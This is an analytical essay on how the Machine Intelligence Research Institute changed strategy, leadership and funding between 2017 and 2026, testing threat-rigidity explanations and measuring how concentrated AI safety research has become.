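The *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) describes 2021 and 2022 as a period of looking for better plans. MIRI supported Agent Foundations and what remained of the 2017 program on a smaller scale. It also helped set up a shared workspace for other groups concerned with AI risk, such as Redwood Research, an alignment organization to which it often referred job applicants.

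A MIRI employee, writing on LessWrong with input from colleagues, said that MIRI had no organizational plan for solving alignment. Individual researchers pursued whatever seemed worthwhile to them. MIRI would try to get funding for any idea with "a tiny scrap of hope", whether or not the work took place at MIRI. The employee expected MIRI to put all its resources behind an idea if it showed a significant amount of hope, but no idea did.

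The Visible Thoughts Project, which MIRI announced in November 2021, was one of the long shots. MIRI offered a bounty of more than $1 million for a new kind of data set that could train AI models to show more of their inner workings. *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) announced that MIRI was shutting the project down. Although the project failed, it is useful evidence about rigidity because MIRI had spent three years trying to avoid the methods that companies used, then publicly asked strangers to help make models trained with those methods easier to understand.

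MIRI's leaders also spent more time arguing with people who disagreed with them. In late 2021, MIRI published long conversations about how AI would develop between Yudkowsky and other researchers, including Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. An organization shutting out other views would be unlikely to publish its founder's disagreements in such detail. The conversations show that Yudkowsky was willing to hear objections, but they don't show whether he gave them enough weight.

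Meanwhile, MIRI's leaders became more public about their pessimism. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. On April Fools' Day 2022, he published a post presenting "Death with Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. He argued that humanity was almost certain to fail, but that people should keep trying to improve its chances, and that even a small improvement would make the failure more dignified. Because of the date, readers could not be sure how seriously to take the post. One reader later called it a resignation to death, and someone who defended MIRI's honesty conceded that it was needlessly confusing.

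Soares later wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had not seen many hopeful paths. Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's chief operating officer, thought it had been hard on the institute that its founder and its chief executive both showed their despair so openly.

Staw and colleagues expected groups to become less cohesive when they doubt they can overcome a threat. MIRI in these years resembles such a group more than a rigid organization. People left or pursued their own directions, the leaders offered no common plan, and the chief executive stepped down in 2023. But the resemblance is loose. MIRI's researchers already had considerable freedom before 2020, and any research institute may lack direction for a while after its main project fails, even if nobody there is afraid.

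### The turn to the public

MIRI ended its search in 2023 by making research its third priority. Its first was now to persuade major governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people, and its second was to explain the danger to a wide audience. Some of the research would now support the policy work.

MIRI gave several reasons. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and these staff now found it more plausible that someone could build a world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. In a poll that fall, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years.

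Meanwhile, the public had responded better than MIRI expected. In February 2023 Yudkowsky was interviewed on the podcast *Bankless*, and in March he called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. The article was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spoke out about the danger, and the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The majority leader opened a United States Senate forum by asking participants, including Bourgon, how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

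MIRI therefore had two reasons to change. It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and more hopeful about governments. Even so, Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed very unlikely to succeed, though more likely than any other plan MIRI knew of.

On May 29, 2024, MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy whose blunter objective was to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide. In the meantime, it asked governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch," the legal and technical means to stop dangerous development if they later decided to. MIRI still hoped that people would eventually build such systems safely, so it did not want development to stop forever.

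Gretta Duleba, who managed MIRI's communications, reported that several people had urged MIRI to be more diplomatic and to stay closer to accepted opinion. She rejected the advice. She argued that other organizations were already working through compromise and that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them. She also doubted that a softened message could motivate drastic measures. She acknowledged that MIRI was fairly new to this work and very likely making some mistakes.

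MIRI then had to build the teams to carry out the strategy. According to Mitchell Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, the communications team had two people at the start of 2024, one of whom had done most of the work alone since 2014. MIRI had hired three more people by late April. A new technical governance team studied how governments might monitor the chips used to train AI and what an international halt would require.

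By late 2025 MIRI's communications team had about seven full-time members, including Soares and Yudkowsky, whose book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list that year. The governance team helped draft a treaty to accompany the book, then developed the draft into a fuller international agreement. According to MIRI (2025), several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI thought it was too early to say how much of this would lead to action. MIRI still supported a small amount of technical alignment research.

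In 2026, MIRI began publishing *AI StopWatch*, a daily news and commentary service. MIRI also wrote an opinion article for *The Hill* calling on the United States to lead a global halt, and its governance researchers had six papers accepted at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. It also published a memo collecting statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures in favor of international cooperation on AI. Eight years after adopting its nondisclosure policy, MIRI was publishing frequently, but little of it was the kind of technical alignment research that the policy was meant to protect.

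### Was campaigning a new attempt or an old habit?

MIRI has changed its main activity several times. It began in 2000 by trying to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI, because Yudkowsky assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it concentrated on building communities interested in existential risk and clear thinking. It moved to mathematical research in 2013, to engineering in 2017 and to public campaigning in 2023.

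One could describe the latest change as a return to the dominant response, with MIRI going back to what its founder did best after its research failed. Yudkowsky had made his name with essays for general readers, and MIRI had spent about six years building an audience before it became mainly a research institute.

Howe's account makes it less convincing that campaigning was MIRI's best-learned routine, because a familiar routine should have gone more smoothly. The new staff had to write for people who were less technical and knew less about the subject than MIRI's usual readers, and many of their drafts failed. Senior staff knew from long experience how clever people in their own circle misunderstood the argument, while the new writers had taught difficult ideas to more ordinary audiences. Each side often doubted that the other's approach would work, and by the spring of 2024 Duleba had concluded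 that these disagreements were a major obstacle to finishing anything.

Some of MIRI's old ways of working survived the change of subject. It insisted on the same precision in public writing that it had expected in technical arguments, and it missed its planned 2024 launch dates for a new website. Howe reported that some colleagues were disappointed by how little the team had published. For 2025, the team planned to err on the side of speaking promptly, even when it was not fully satisfied with the wording. MIRI's persistence in old habits resembles the routine rigidity that Gilbert found at newspapers, except that MIRI's staff noticed the problem within a year and tried to correct it.

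A harder objection to the favorable reading is that MIRI's leaders kept the same core beliefs through all of these changes since 2017. They continued to think that nobody could safely control a superhuman AI built with methods like today's, and that most other alignment researchers were avoiding the central difficulties. One commenter on the 2024 update thought MIRI was overconfident in its own basic concepts. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever formed original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar intellectual backgrounds, so their failure was weak evidence about whether it could be solved. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a mistaken idea of absolute rest, until Einstein's new concepts allowed rapid progress.

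Another commenter, who had disagreed with MIRI since 2011, remembered it as overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly, and now suspected it was overconfident that alignment was too difficult. If he is right, MIRI's continued certainty after reversing its conclusion could be a form of rigidity. Threat rigidity theory doesn't clearly predict this, though, because it is more about what organizations do under threat than how confident their leaders are. MIRI would reply that its beliefs stayed the same because the evidence kept supporting them, and nobody can settle that disagreement by studying the organization.

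MIRI also went from one large bet to another. In 2020 it had considered becoming a home for diverse approaches, and in January 2024 it still planned to invest in a portfolio of research and expand the research team. But in June 2024, MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. One reader asked why MIRI, which wanted to halt AI, would stop supporting research on the problems that a halt was supposed to allow time to solve. A staff member answered that MIRI remained open to alignment projects, including ones that would be useful only if a halt happened, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations.

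Perhaps the routine MIRI repeats is to choose the plan that seems most hopeful and commit nearly all its resources to it. The staff member's earlier promise to go all-in on any sufficiently hopeful idea fits this. But this routine does not stop MIRI from abandoning its plans, and small organizations often have good reasons to concentrate on one plan. The habit also seems to predate the alarms of 2017 and 2023.

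MIRI's message has recently become somewhat less narrow. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* quoted Yudkowsky objecting to the use of "AI safety" for both preventing extinction and making banks' lending decisions fair. *AI StopWatch*, by contrast, covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI said it hoped this would make readers who were not already worried about extinction more willing to consider its view of the long-term danger. The wider coverage is therefore a new way of pursuing the same goal.

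Overall, the direction test counts against threat rigidity. MIRI tried a program that required new skills, gave it up after about three years, and then moved into a field for which it had to hire most of its staff. The objections show that MIRI kept some beliefs and habits, as nearly every organization does when it changes course, but not that fear drove it back to a familiar activity.

### Did MIRI dismiss outreach for too long?

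Changing course late can still be a sign of rigidity. Restriction of information includes considering fewer alternatives, and for years MIRI gave little attention to the alternative it eventually adopted. Anna Salamon said in 2018 that MIRI mostly left politics and outreach to others. In 2024, MIRI said the obstacles to an international agreement had seemed so obvious that, until recently, it had much more hope in a technical solution.

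Andrew Critch, who left MIRI around 2017 to return to academia, has argued that people around LessWrong systematically underestimated outsiders. Around the beginning of 2023, he recalled trying for years to convince them that ordinary people could easily understand the danger. His evidence was informal, mostly conversations with Uber drivers, academics and people he met at social events, who grasped that something smarter than us could outsmart us and cause trouble. But he found it "fraught to even suggest" working with outsiders on the problem, and he thought he had heard someone call people in AI governance delusional for believing that governments could coordinate.

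A person who helped run LessWrong disagreed, saying that community members suggested coordination all the time and that the real dispute was over what outsiders would do once they understood. Many people who learned that AI might be extremely powerful had responded by trying to build it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had pointed out to Critch that governments had not even banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Another participant noted that many people also believe that aliens visit Earth, so people's agreement did not show that they had understood the argument or would act sensibly.

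MIRI's surprise gives Critch's complaint some support. MIRI wrote that the public and policymakers had been more receptive than it expected, and that many non-specialists' first reactions were quite reasonable. It could have learned some of this earlier with little effort, by commissioning a survey or sending a few staff to talk to people outside its usual circle. It seems to have relied on a low opinion of the public that it had not seriously tested.

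MIRI had an argument for neglecting outreach, though. In MIRI's 2018 announcement, Soares argued that warnings about AI had spread among scientists only after the people giving them had cleared up their own confusion. He thought campaigning in 1998 would have done little good, because serious scientists would have noticed that the ideas did not yet make sense. This explains why someone might do research before outreach, but by 2018 he believed the basic case had become clear enough for a 14-year-old to learn from a book. His argument also concerned scientists, so MIRI could learn little from it about how voters or legislators would react.

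Public opinion may also have changed. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and let millions of people talk to an AI system themselves. An article like Yudkowsky's might have found few readers five years earlier. Critch's conversations in taxis suggest that people would have understood it, but that doesn't mean they would have demanded a treaty.

This is probably the best evidence of restricted thinking in MIRI's change of strategy, but it does not clearly point to threat as the cause. MIRI was leaving politics to others before its leaders were most pessimistic, and it took up public campaigning when they were more frightened than before. A group that enjoyed mathematics and distrusted politics could have made the same mistake without being afraid.

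### Who made the decisions?

Constriction of control would mean that fewer or more senior people made the decisions as the danger grew. The public record shows who mainly took part in most of MIRI's large decisions, but little about how they reached them.

| Decision | People known to have driven it | What happened to the staff or to dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Begin the 2017 program | Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares supplied the ideas | Researchers could keep working on other problems |
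| Scale it back in 2020 | Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope in it | Some staff left, some changed projects and some tried to rescue it |
| Turn to policy and communication in 2023 | MIRI's leaders, with Bourgon becoming chief executive that year | MIRI published a colleague's dissent |
| Part with the Agent Foundations team in 2024 | Senior leaders, after Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the work | The team left after months of discussion |

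Soares and Yudkowsky's ideas helped start the 2017 program, and it stopped being MIRI's main project because they lost hope. MIRI also said that they had originally "sponsored" the Agent Foundations team. An institute this dependent on two people's judgment is vulnerable if both make the same mistake. But threat rigidity requires a change in influence, and they had as much in 2017 as in 2024.

The clearest formal change was a modest one in the other direction: MIRI's chief executive no longer had a seat on the board that oversees the organization. Until October 2023, Soares was the chief executive, a senior researcher and a board member. When Bourgon replaced him as chief executive, MIRI explained that Soares would stay on the board and Bourgon would not join it, which is why Bourgon took the title of CEO instead of executive director.

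The change may have made less difference than the titles suggest. Soares said it largely confirmed the existing arrangement, since Bourgon had run MIRI day to day for many years. Bourgon agreed that he had gradually taken on much of a chief executive's work, but said that Soares had still been in charge and had strongly influenced the institute's culture. Bourgon hoped to do more to raise morale. Soares did not lose much influence, since he became MIRI's president in the same reshuffle and later one of its most visible spokesmen.

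In a footnote to Bourgon's first strategy update, his colleague Lisa Thiergart, who had commented on the draft, disagreed with the decision to put policy and communications ahead of research. She thought MIRI had a greater advantage in research in the medium to long term, and she wanted more staff who could do experiments. She favored technical arguments aimed at regulators, scientific advisers and decision makers at AI companies over philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also expected influencing those companies to achieve more over the next one to three years than regulation would.

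MIRI did not adopt her order of priorities, but it did some of what she recommended. Its technical governance team commented on draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and later took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. Organizations rarely print a colleague's objection beneath a new chief executive's first major announcement, and MIRI's decision to do so suggests that its leaders were not trying to enforce agreement about strategy.

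MIRI did require agreement on more basic questions. Howe found that his colleagues differed more than he had expected on how MIRI should persuade people and whom it should address, but everyone agreed about the nature of the danger and the need for a global halt. The communications strategy required the first few hires to share MIRI's perspective, although MIRI hoped to hire good writers later and teach them its views. This requirement makes sense for a campaign, which needs people who believe in it, but it also made anyone on the team unlikely to ask whether the campaign should exist.

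MIRI did seek some outside advice. During 2024 the team adjusted its plans after talking to trusted advisers and policy experts in Washington, tried rapid message-testing services and held long conversations with people who had varying knowledge of the subject. Critics on LessWrong wanted it to answer technically informed skeptics as well. One guessed that Matthew Barnett, a frequent critic of MIRI, had put about a hundred times as much effort into engaging with MIRI as MIRI had put into engaging with him. Another commenter replied that few organizations in the field had published more exchanges with their critics, and that policymakers new to the subject deserved priority. MIRI had itself written that it needed technical audiences to test its ideas, and a shift toward policymakers can reduce that testing.

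The decision about Agent Foundations had the most serious consequences for people who disagreed, because they lost their jobs. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus or letting it operate independently under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, with its own restricted funding, but decided against both. Demski wrote that dealing with the decision process took up much of his research time in the first half of 2024. The researchers evidently had a chance to argue their case, and the leaders considered more than one alternative. Neither fact fits a sudden tightening of control. A LessWrong user who helped the team look for a new home at first thought MIRI was making a serious mistake. After talking with the researchers, he concluded that they would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agenda than staying in an organization that no longer believed in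 their work.

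## How much of the pattern does funding explain?

MIRI still had money when it parted with its Agent Foundations team in 2024, so running out was not the reason. It expected to end that year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years (MIRI, 2024). Earlier in the year it had expected a smaller reserve, but nothing close to a crisis. A shortage of money is the usual financial explanation for a narrow organization, but having plenty can also change how an organization behaves.

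When money runs short, managers tend to protect the work they consider essential and cut everything else, such as workshops, visitors and side projects. They may do this out of fear for the organization's survival, as threat rigidity theory predicts, or because a smaller budget pays for fewer people. But scarcity also gives a nonprofit a reason to be more open, since it has to persuade donors that its work is worth supporting. The scarcity explanation therefore predicts a narrower agenda and more publicity.

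Slack, or money to spare, has nearly the opposite effect. It lets an organization stop explaining itself to outsiders, because the organization can survive losing the donors who want explanations. If slack explains MIRI's secrecy, MIRI should have become secretive after its income rose and while it was growing. But slack only makes secrecy less risky, and an organization also needs a reason to want it.

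### What Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought of MIRI

In 2015, MIRI took in $1.6 million and spent slightly more. Its summer appeal that year, the biggest it had run, raised $631,957 from 263 donors, according to Soares (2015). In 2016, MIRI sought support from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

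Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It found MIRI's work unusually hard to judge, so it asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight outside academics examined the papers. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

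The advisers were unimpressed, and Open Philanthropy summarized the total output as roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers generally doubted that solving the Agent Foundations problems was crucial to reducing the danger from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

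MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the research was going well. If it was right, the verdict is weak evidence about the quality of the research. The review does show how hard MIRI found it to explain itself. Its senior staff had put several times as much effort into the review as nonprofits normally do for a grant that rewards participation, and still failed to persuade most of the advisers.

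Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it doubted its own assessment of MIRI, and partly because MIRI's approach was so different from everyone else's that funding it would make the field more diverse. But it warned that in two or three years it would be unlikely to keep renewing its support without a stronger case for the research.

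That case came from logical induction, one of the five results. MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so the academics did not see it. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation and wrote reviews. So a funder could get expert opinions on unpublished research, and MIRI could have offered donors something similar after 2018.

After MIRI released the result, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation reviewed it very favorably. This review was the main reason Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). Open Philanthropy was still skeptical of MIRI's research, on balance, after hearing from its advisers. Publishing the result thus helped MIRI get some of the money that later let it afford secrecy.

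The grants do not appear to have narrowed MIRI's agenda. They were for general support, so MIRI could spend them as it saw fit. In 2016, Open Philanthropy hoped that MIRI's new machine learning agenda might be better than its mathematics, and said that impressive results from that agenda were one thing that could justify renewal. A year later MIRI started looking for an alternative to gradient descent, although its largest funder had encouraged a different direction.

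### Secrecy followed a windfall

MIRI received other large donations in 2017 besides Open Philanthropy's larger grant. In May, an anonymous investor gave $1.01 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In December, a fundraiser brought in $2,504,625 from 358 donors, double its highest target. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) reported that cryptocurrency made up 66 percent of that total, including $763,970 from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum. Cryptocurrency prices were near a peak that month, which explains much of the windfall's timing.

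The table combines Open Philanthropy's figures for 2015 and 2016 with those from MIRI's budgets, annual reviews and appeals, including MIRI (2019).

| Year | Income, or the main gifts where no total is available | Spending | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.6 million | $1.65 million | |
| 2016 | $1.6–2 million expected, plus $500,000 from Open Philanthropy | $1.73 million | $2.4–2.6 million |
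| 2017 | About $5.8 million | $2.1 million | |
| 2018 | Just over $5.1 million | Just over $3.75 million | About 1.5 years of planned spending |
| 2019 | $2.65 million from Open Philanthropy over two years; $601,120 from the fundraiser | About $6 million | 1.2–1.4 years |
| 2020 | About $6.4 million | $7.7 million | |
| 2021 | Two gifts worth about $20 million | | |
| 2022 | | $5.4 million | |
| 2024 | | About $5.6 million | $16 million |
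| 2025 | $3.4 million from the fundraiser | About $7.1 million | $10 million before the fundraiser |

MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy in November 2018, when its income was about three times its 2015 level. It was also raising some salaries and paying more for experienced researchers. Income had fallen 12 percent from 2017, but MIRI regarded that year as an outlier and thought its growth was continuing. The slack test therefore counts clearly against scarcity as the cause of the policy.

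In 2016, Soares told Open Philanthropy that he would spend no additional time on fundraising if MIRI had a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves. In November 2018, MIRI expected to spend about $3.5 million that year. Its reserves would cover 1.5 years at the $4.8 million it planned to spend in 2019, which implies that it held about $7.2 million, or two years of spending at its 2018 rate. MIRI had reached his threshold just as it stopped making explanation a priority, though it kept raising money because it wanted to grow.

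However, slack does not explain why MIRI chose secrecy. In 2016, Soares planned to put any money beyond that level into prizes for solving open problems in AI safety. MIRI wanted to offer $5 million in prizes, which would have brought more outsiders into its research. Two years later, MIRI was instead spending its unexpected money on recruitment, salaries and a more private office. Soares cited easier funding only as something that made nondisclosure workable.

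Slack also fits the order of events poorly if Jessica Taylor correctly recalled that MIRI became secretive in early 2017, before the May gift, the October grant and the December fundraiser. MIRI was not poor then, but the previous autumn its reserves had covered only about 1.2 to 1.4 years of spending. Slack can help explain why MIRI extended secrecy to most of its research in 2018, but probably not why secret projects began.

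### Did donors punish secrecy?

Soares had expected nondisclosure to discourage donors, but the number who gave to MIRI's next fundraiser barely changed. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) reports $951,817 from 348 people. That was far less money than in 2017, but the share given in cryptocurrency had fallen from 66 percent to about 6 percent.

A year later, MIRI asked for $1 million and received $601,120 from about 259 donors. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) listed eight possible reasons for the shortfall, including low cryptocurrency prices, changes in American tax law, fewer matching offers, the absence of any gift over $100,000, and nondisclosure. Several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with the nondisclosure policy or could no longer tell whether the research deserved their money. The donor count fell partly because more people gave anonymously in 2019 and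 MIRI counted them all as one donor. Secrecy evidently cost MIRI some donations, but nobody can separate its effect from those of the other factors.

Open Philanthropy kept funding MIRI after MIRI announced the policy. In February 2019, three months after the announcement, it recommended new support that eventually came to $2,652,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) explains that a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. It refers readers to earlier assessments of MIRI's strengths and weaknesses and describes no new technical review. In 2020, Open Philanthropy used the same procedure to set a two-year grant of $7,703,750.

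As a result, MIRI came to depend much more on a single funder. Open Philanthropy gave it $1.4 million in 2018, about 27 percent of that year's income. In 2020, Open Philanthropy had given it $4.38 million by December, 69 percent of what MIRI had received that year. Another $903,000 came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant program funded mostly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and about $1.1 million came from everyone else.

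Large donors make secrecy easier to sustain because an institute can explain itself privately to a few people instead of publishing for hundreds. It is unclear whether MIRI did this, because Open Philanthropy's grant pages contain no indication that anyone there examined the 2017 program. If nobody did, MIRI had lost the scrutiny of small donors without getting much from its largest donor. The committee may have relied on its members' general trust in MIRI's people, which would be a form of insularity in the funder.

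MIRI's leaders gave up on the 2017 program in the year of this record grant, so a shortage of money can't have forced that decision either.

### Money did not drive MIRI to the public

Two gifts in 2021 gave MIRI more financial slack than it had ever had. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor, who had also given $1.01 million in 2017, donated tokens that MIRI sold for $15,592,829. The donor let MIRI spend up to $2.5 million a year for the next four years and the remaining $5.6 million or so from 2025. Vitalik Buterin then unexpectedly gave $4,378,159, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). Together, the gifts were worth more than two and a half times MIRI's highest annual spending.

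Slack does not automatically lead to secrecy. In the year of its second windfall, MIRI published debates and offered a public bounty instead of becoming even more closed. The money gave MIRI the freedom to do without an audience, but by then its leaders wanted one.

MIRI turned to public communication in 2023, when these gifts still supported it comfortably and well before it had any pressing need for small donations. It planned a fundraiser for 2024 but dropped the idea because it had spent less than expected and its investments had done well. Its first public appeal in six years came in December 2025, when it had about $10 million and was aiming for two years of reserves.

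Managers can anticipate a shortage. MIRI said in 2024 that its new message was simpler than its old research and might be easier to fund. But it thought the new work might also be harder to fund, and said it did not know how many of its earlier donors would support communications and policy work. If MIRI had changed its strategy to attract money, it would probably have tried to find this out before hiring two new teams.

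MIRI's 2025 appeal had mixed results. It sought $6 million and received $1,802,437 from about 350 donors, plus $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. More than half the donors were new, and they gave 38 percent of the money. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) called this its largest fundraiser ever, which is true only if the matching grant is included.

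MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising the rest. Then an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January, and Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterward. Of the $16.3 million from the campaign and these two gifts, Moskovitz supplied 61 percent and the roughly 350 people who answered the appeal supplied 11 percent. The public campaign brought MIRI many new supporters, but most of the money still came from very few people, and the largest gift came from Moskovitz, whose fortune had financed MIRI's old funder.

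### The same judges for many organizations

Nobody appears to publish a complete account of who paid for AI safety work in 2025 or 2026. Any estimate of the largest funders' share would also depend on whether it included the safety teams that AI companies fund themselves. MIRI's income is one well-documented case, but MIRI has a famous founder and a bestselling book, so it may attract more small donors than most organizations do.

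Grant records show that the same people often judged many applicants. Open Philanthropy reported that the committee that decided how much to give MIRI in 2020 also set the size of two grants, totaling $7.5 million, to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. Longterm Wiki's *Ought — General Support (2020)*, a copy of another grant page, shows that the committee set the size of a grant to Ought, about $1.6 million, for which Ought studied how to break hard questions into smaller ones. The committee also handled a $450,000 grant to the Centre for the Governance of AI.

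Funders that seemed separate were also connected. In April 2020, MIRI (2020) announced $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which the Centre for Effective Altruism managed. Open Philanthropy had tried to bring another major donor, BitMEX cryptocurrency exchange co-founder Ben Delo, into its own grant to MIRI that year. It later dropped the partnership, and other funders covered his $1.46 million.

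Advisers also worked with more than one funder. Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was one of the four advisers on MIRI's papers. He had earlier helped Open Philanthropy read first-round applications to a grant competition run by the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the $6 million then available would have left a number of promising proposals unfunded, so Open Philanthropy planned to add its own money. Its help enlarged the competition but also spread its adviser's opinions more widely.

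As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each funder has a 20 percent chance of recognizing the value of a sound but unusual idea. A researcher who can apply to only one funder then has a 20 percent chance of getting money. With five funders who judge independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. If all five rely on the same adviser, the chance falls back to 20 percent.

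Adding independent funders can make it more likely that a harmful project gets funded. If each funder has a 5 percent chance of backing such a project by mistake, the chance that at least one of five will back it is about 23 percent. This is the unilateralist's curse again, applied to grants instead of publications. A funder worried about hazardous research therefore has a legitimate reason to consult the same experts as other funders.

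Funders' criteria can steer researchers before anyone rejects an application. In 2016, Open Philanthropy published its staff's suspicion that research on AI risk worked best when closely tied to the latest machine learning. A researcher who reads this and needs a salary has a reason to propose a machine learning project. If enough people do so, many groups will end up with similar topics even if nobody in them is afraid.

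Open Philanthropy's own decisions are the best evidence against this worry. It funded MIRI partly because MIRI disagreed with its advisers' approach, and the committee supported mathematics, governance research and movement building as well as Ought's work. In 2017 it aimed to cover only about half of MIRI's budget, leaving other funders to decide whether MIRI deserved the rest. But its support for 2020 and 2021 exceeded that share, at roughly 60 percent of what MIRI planned to spend.

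Cryptocurrency fortunes have supplied money that does not depend on Open Philanthropy's judgment. The Future of Life Institute reportedly raised about $500 million by selling tokens that Vitalik Buterin donated in 2021, far more than he had thought it could. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026) reports that in March 2026 he distanced himself from some of the institute's recent policy work. A recipient that has already sold a gift can disagree with the donor at much less risk than one awaiting its next annual grant.

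Such gifts also rise and fall with the market. In 2019, some donors told MIRI that they were waiting for a better Ethereum price before giving again, and MIRI suspected that falling cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 had reduced donations to its appeal.

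## Has AI safety research as a whole narrowed, and is the field's youth the reason?

An institute can put nearly all its effort into one idea without narrowing its field if researchers elsewhere pursue different ideas. MIRI looked for approaches that were unpopular with other groups, so by concentrating on a few of them it may have made AI safety research as a whole more varied. We therefore need a measure that covers the whole field to find out whether it has narrowed.

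### Measuring how narrow a field is

Researchers can estimate what share of a field's people, papers or money goes to each agenda, meaning each line of research. The effective number of agendas summarizes those shares:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

If a field's researchers are split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent among four agendas, the squares of these shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which sum to 0.30. The effective number of agendas is 1 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.3, so the field is as concentrated as one with 3.3 agendas of equal size. If the largest agenda grew to 70 percent and the others shrank to 10 percent each, the effective number would fall to 1.9, although all four agendas would still exist.

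The result depends on how finely someone divides the field. If a reviewer split the largest agenda into two with 20 percent each, the effective number would rise from 3.3 to 4.5 without anyone changing what they work on. Comparisons between years are therefore meaningful only if the categories stay the same.

### What the counts show

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers by title and abstract. The papers were accepted at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. The models identified 2,182 papers on AI safety, defined as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and divided them among 19 lines of work.

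| Line of work | What researchers do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its weaknesses | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as intended | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models resist misleading inputs | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | Build filters and other protections | 124 | 5.7% |
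| Scalable oversight | Help people supervise very capable systems | 113 | 5.2% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | Test for harmful or unreliable output | 91 | 4.2% |
| Agent foundations | Develop mathematical theories of reasoning agents | 37 | 1.7% |
| Eleven other lines | Various | 109 | 5.0% |

The three largest of the 19 lines account for 72 percent of the papers, and the effective number of lines is 4.9. Silva also combined the 19 lines into seven broader groups, and the effective number of groups is 4.1.

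Silva also reported how the shares changed over the six years. In 2020, the conferences accepted 34 safety papers. Of these, 56 percent were about understanding models, 18 percent were about agent foundations, and another 18 percent fell into three groups of papers on testing, attacking or constraining models. By 2025, there were 1,282 safety papers. The share for understanding models had fallen to about a third and the share for agent foundations to 0.6 percent, while the other three groups had grown to 60 percent.

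Given those shares, the effective number across the seven groups was at most 2.8 in 2020. It was about 4.2 in 2025, if the three growing groups divided their 60 percent as they did over the whole period. By this measure, the research became more evenly spread, but the 2020 figure is uncertain because a single paper accounted for three percentage points that year.

Agent foundations' share of papers at these conferences fell by a factor of almost 30, from 18 percent of 34 papers to 0.6 percent of 1,282. That drop is misleading, because the number of agent foundations papers barely changed, from six to about eight, while the rest of the field grew.

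Silva's sorting of papers was fairly consistent, since a second language model put 85 percent of a sample in the same group as the first. But the figures cover only the main tracks of conferences, leaving out the workshops, journals, preprints, company reports and blog posts where much alignment research appears. They also can't include unreleased research. MIRI's 2017 program would have added nothing to the total however many people worked on it, so secrecy makes a field look narrower than it is.

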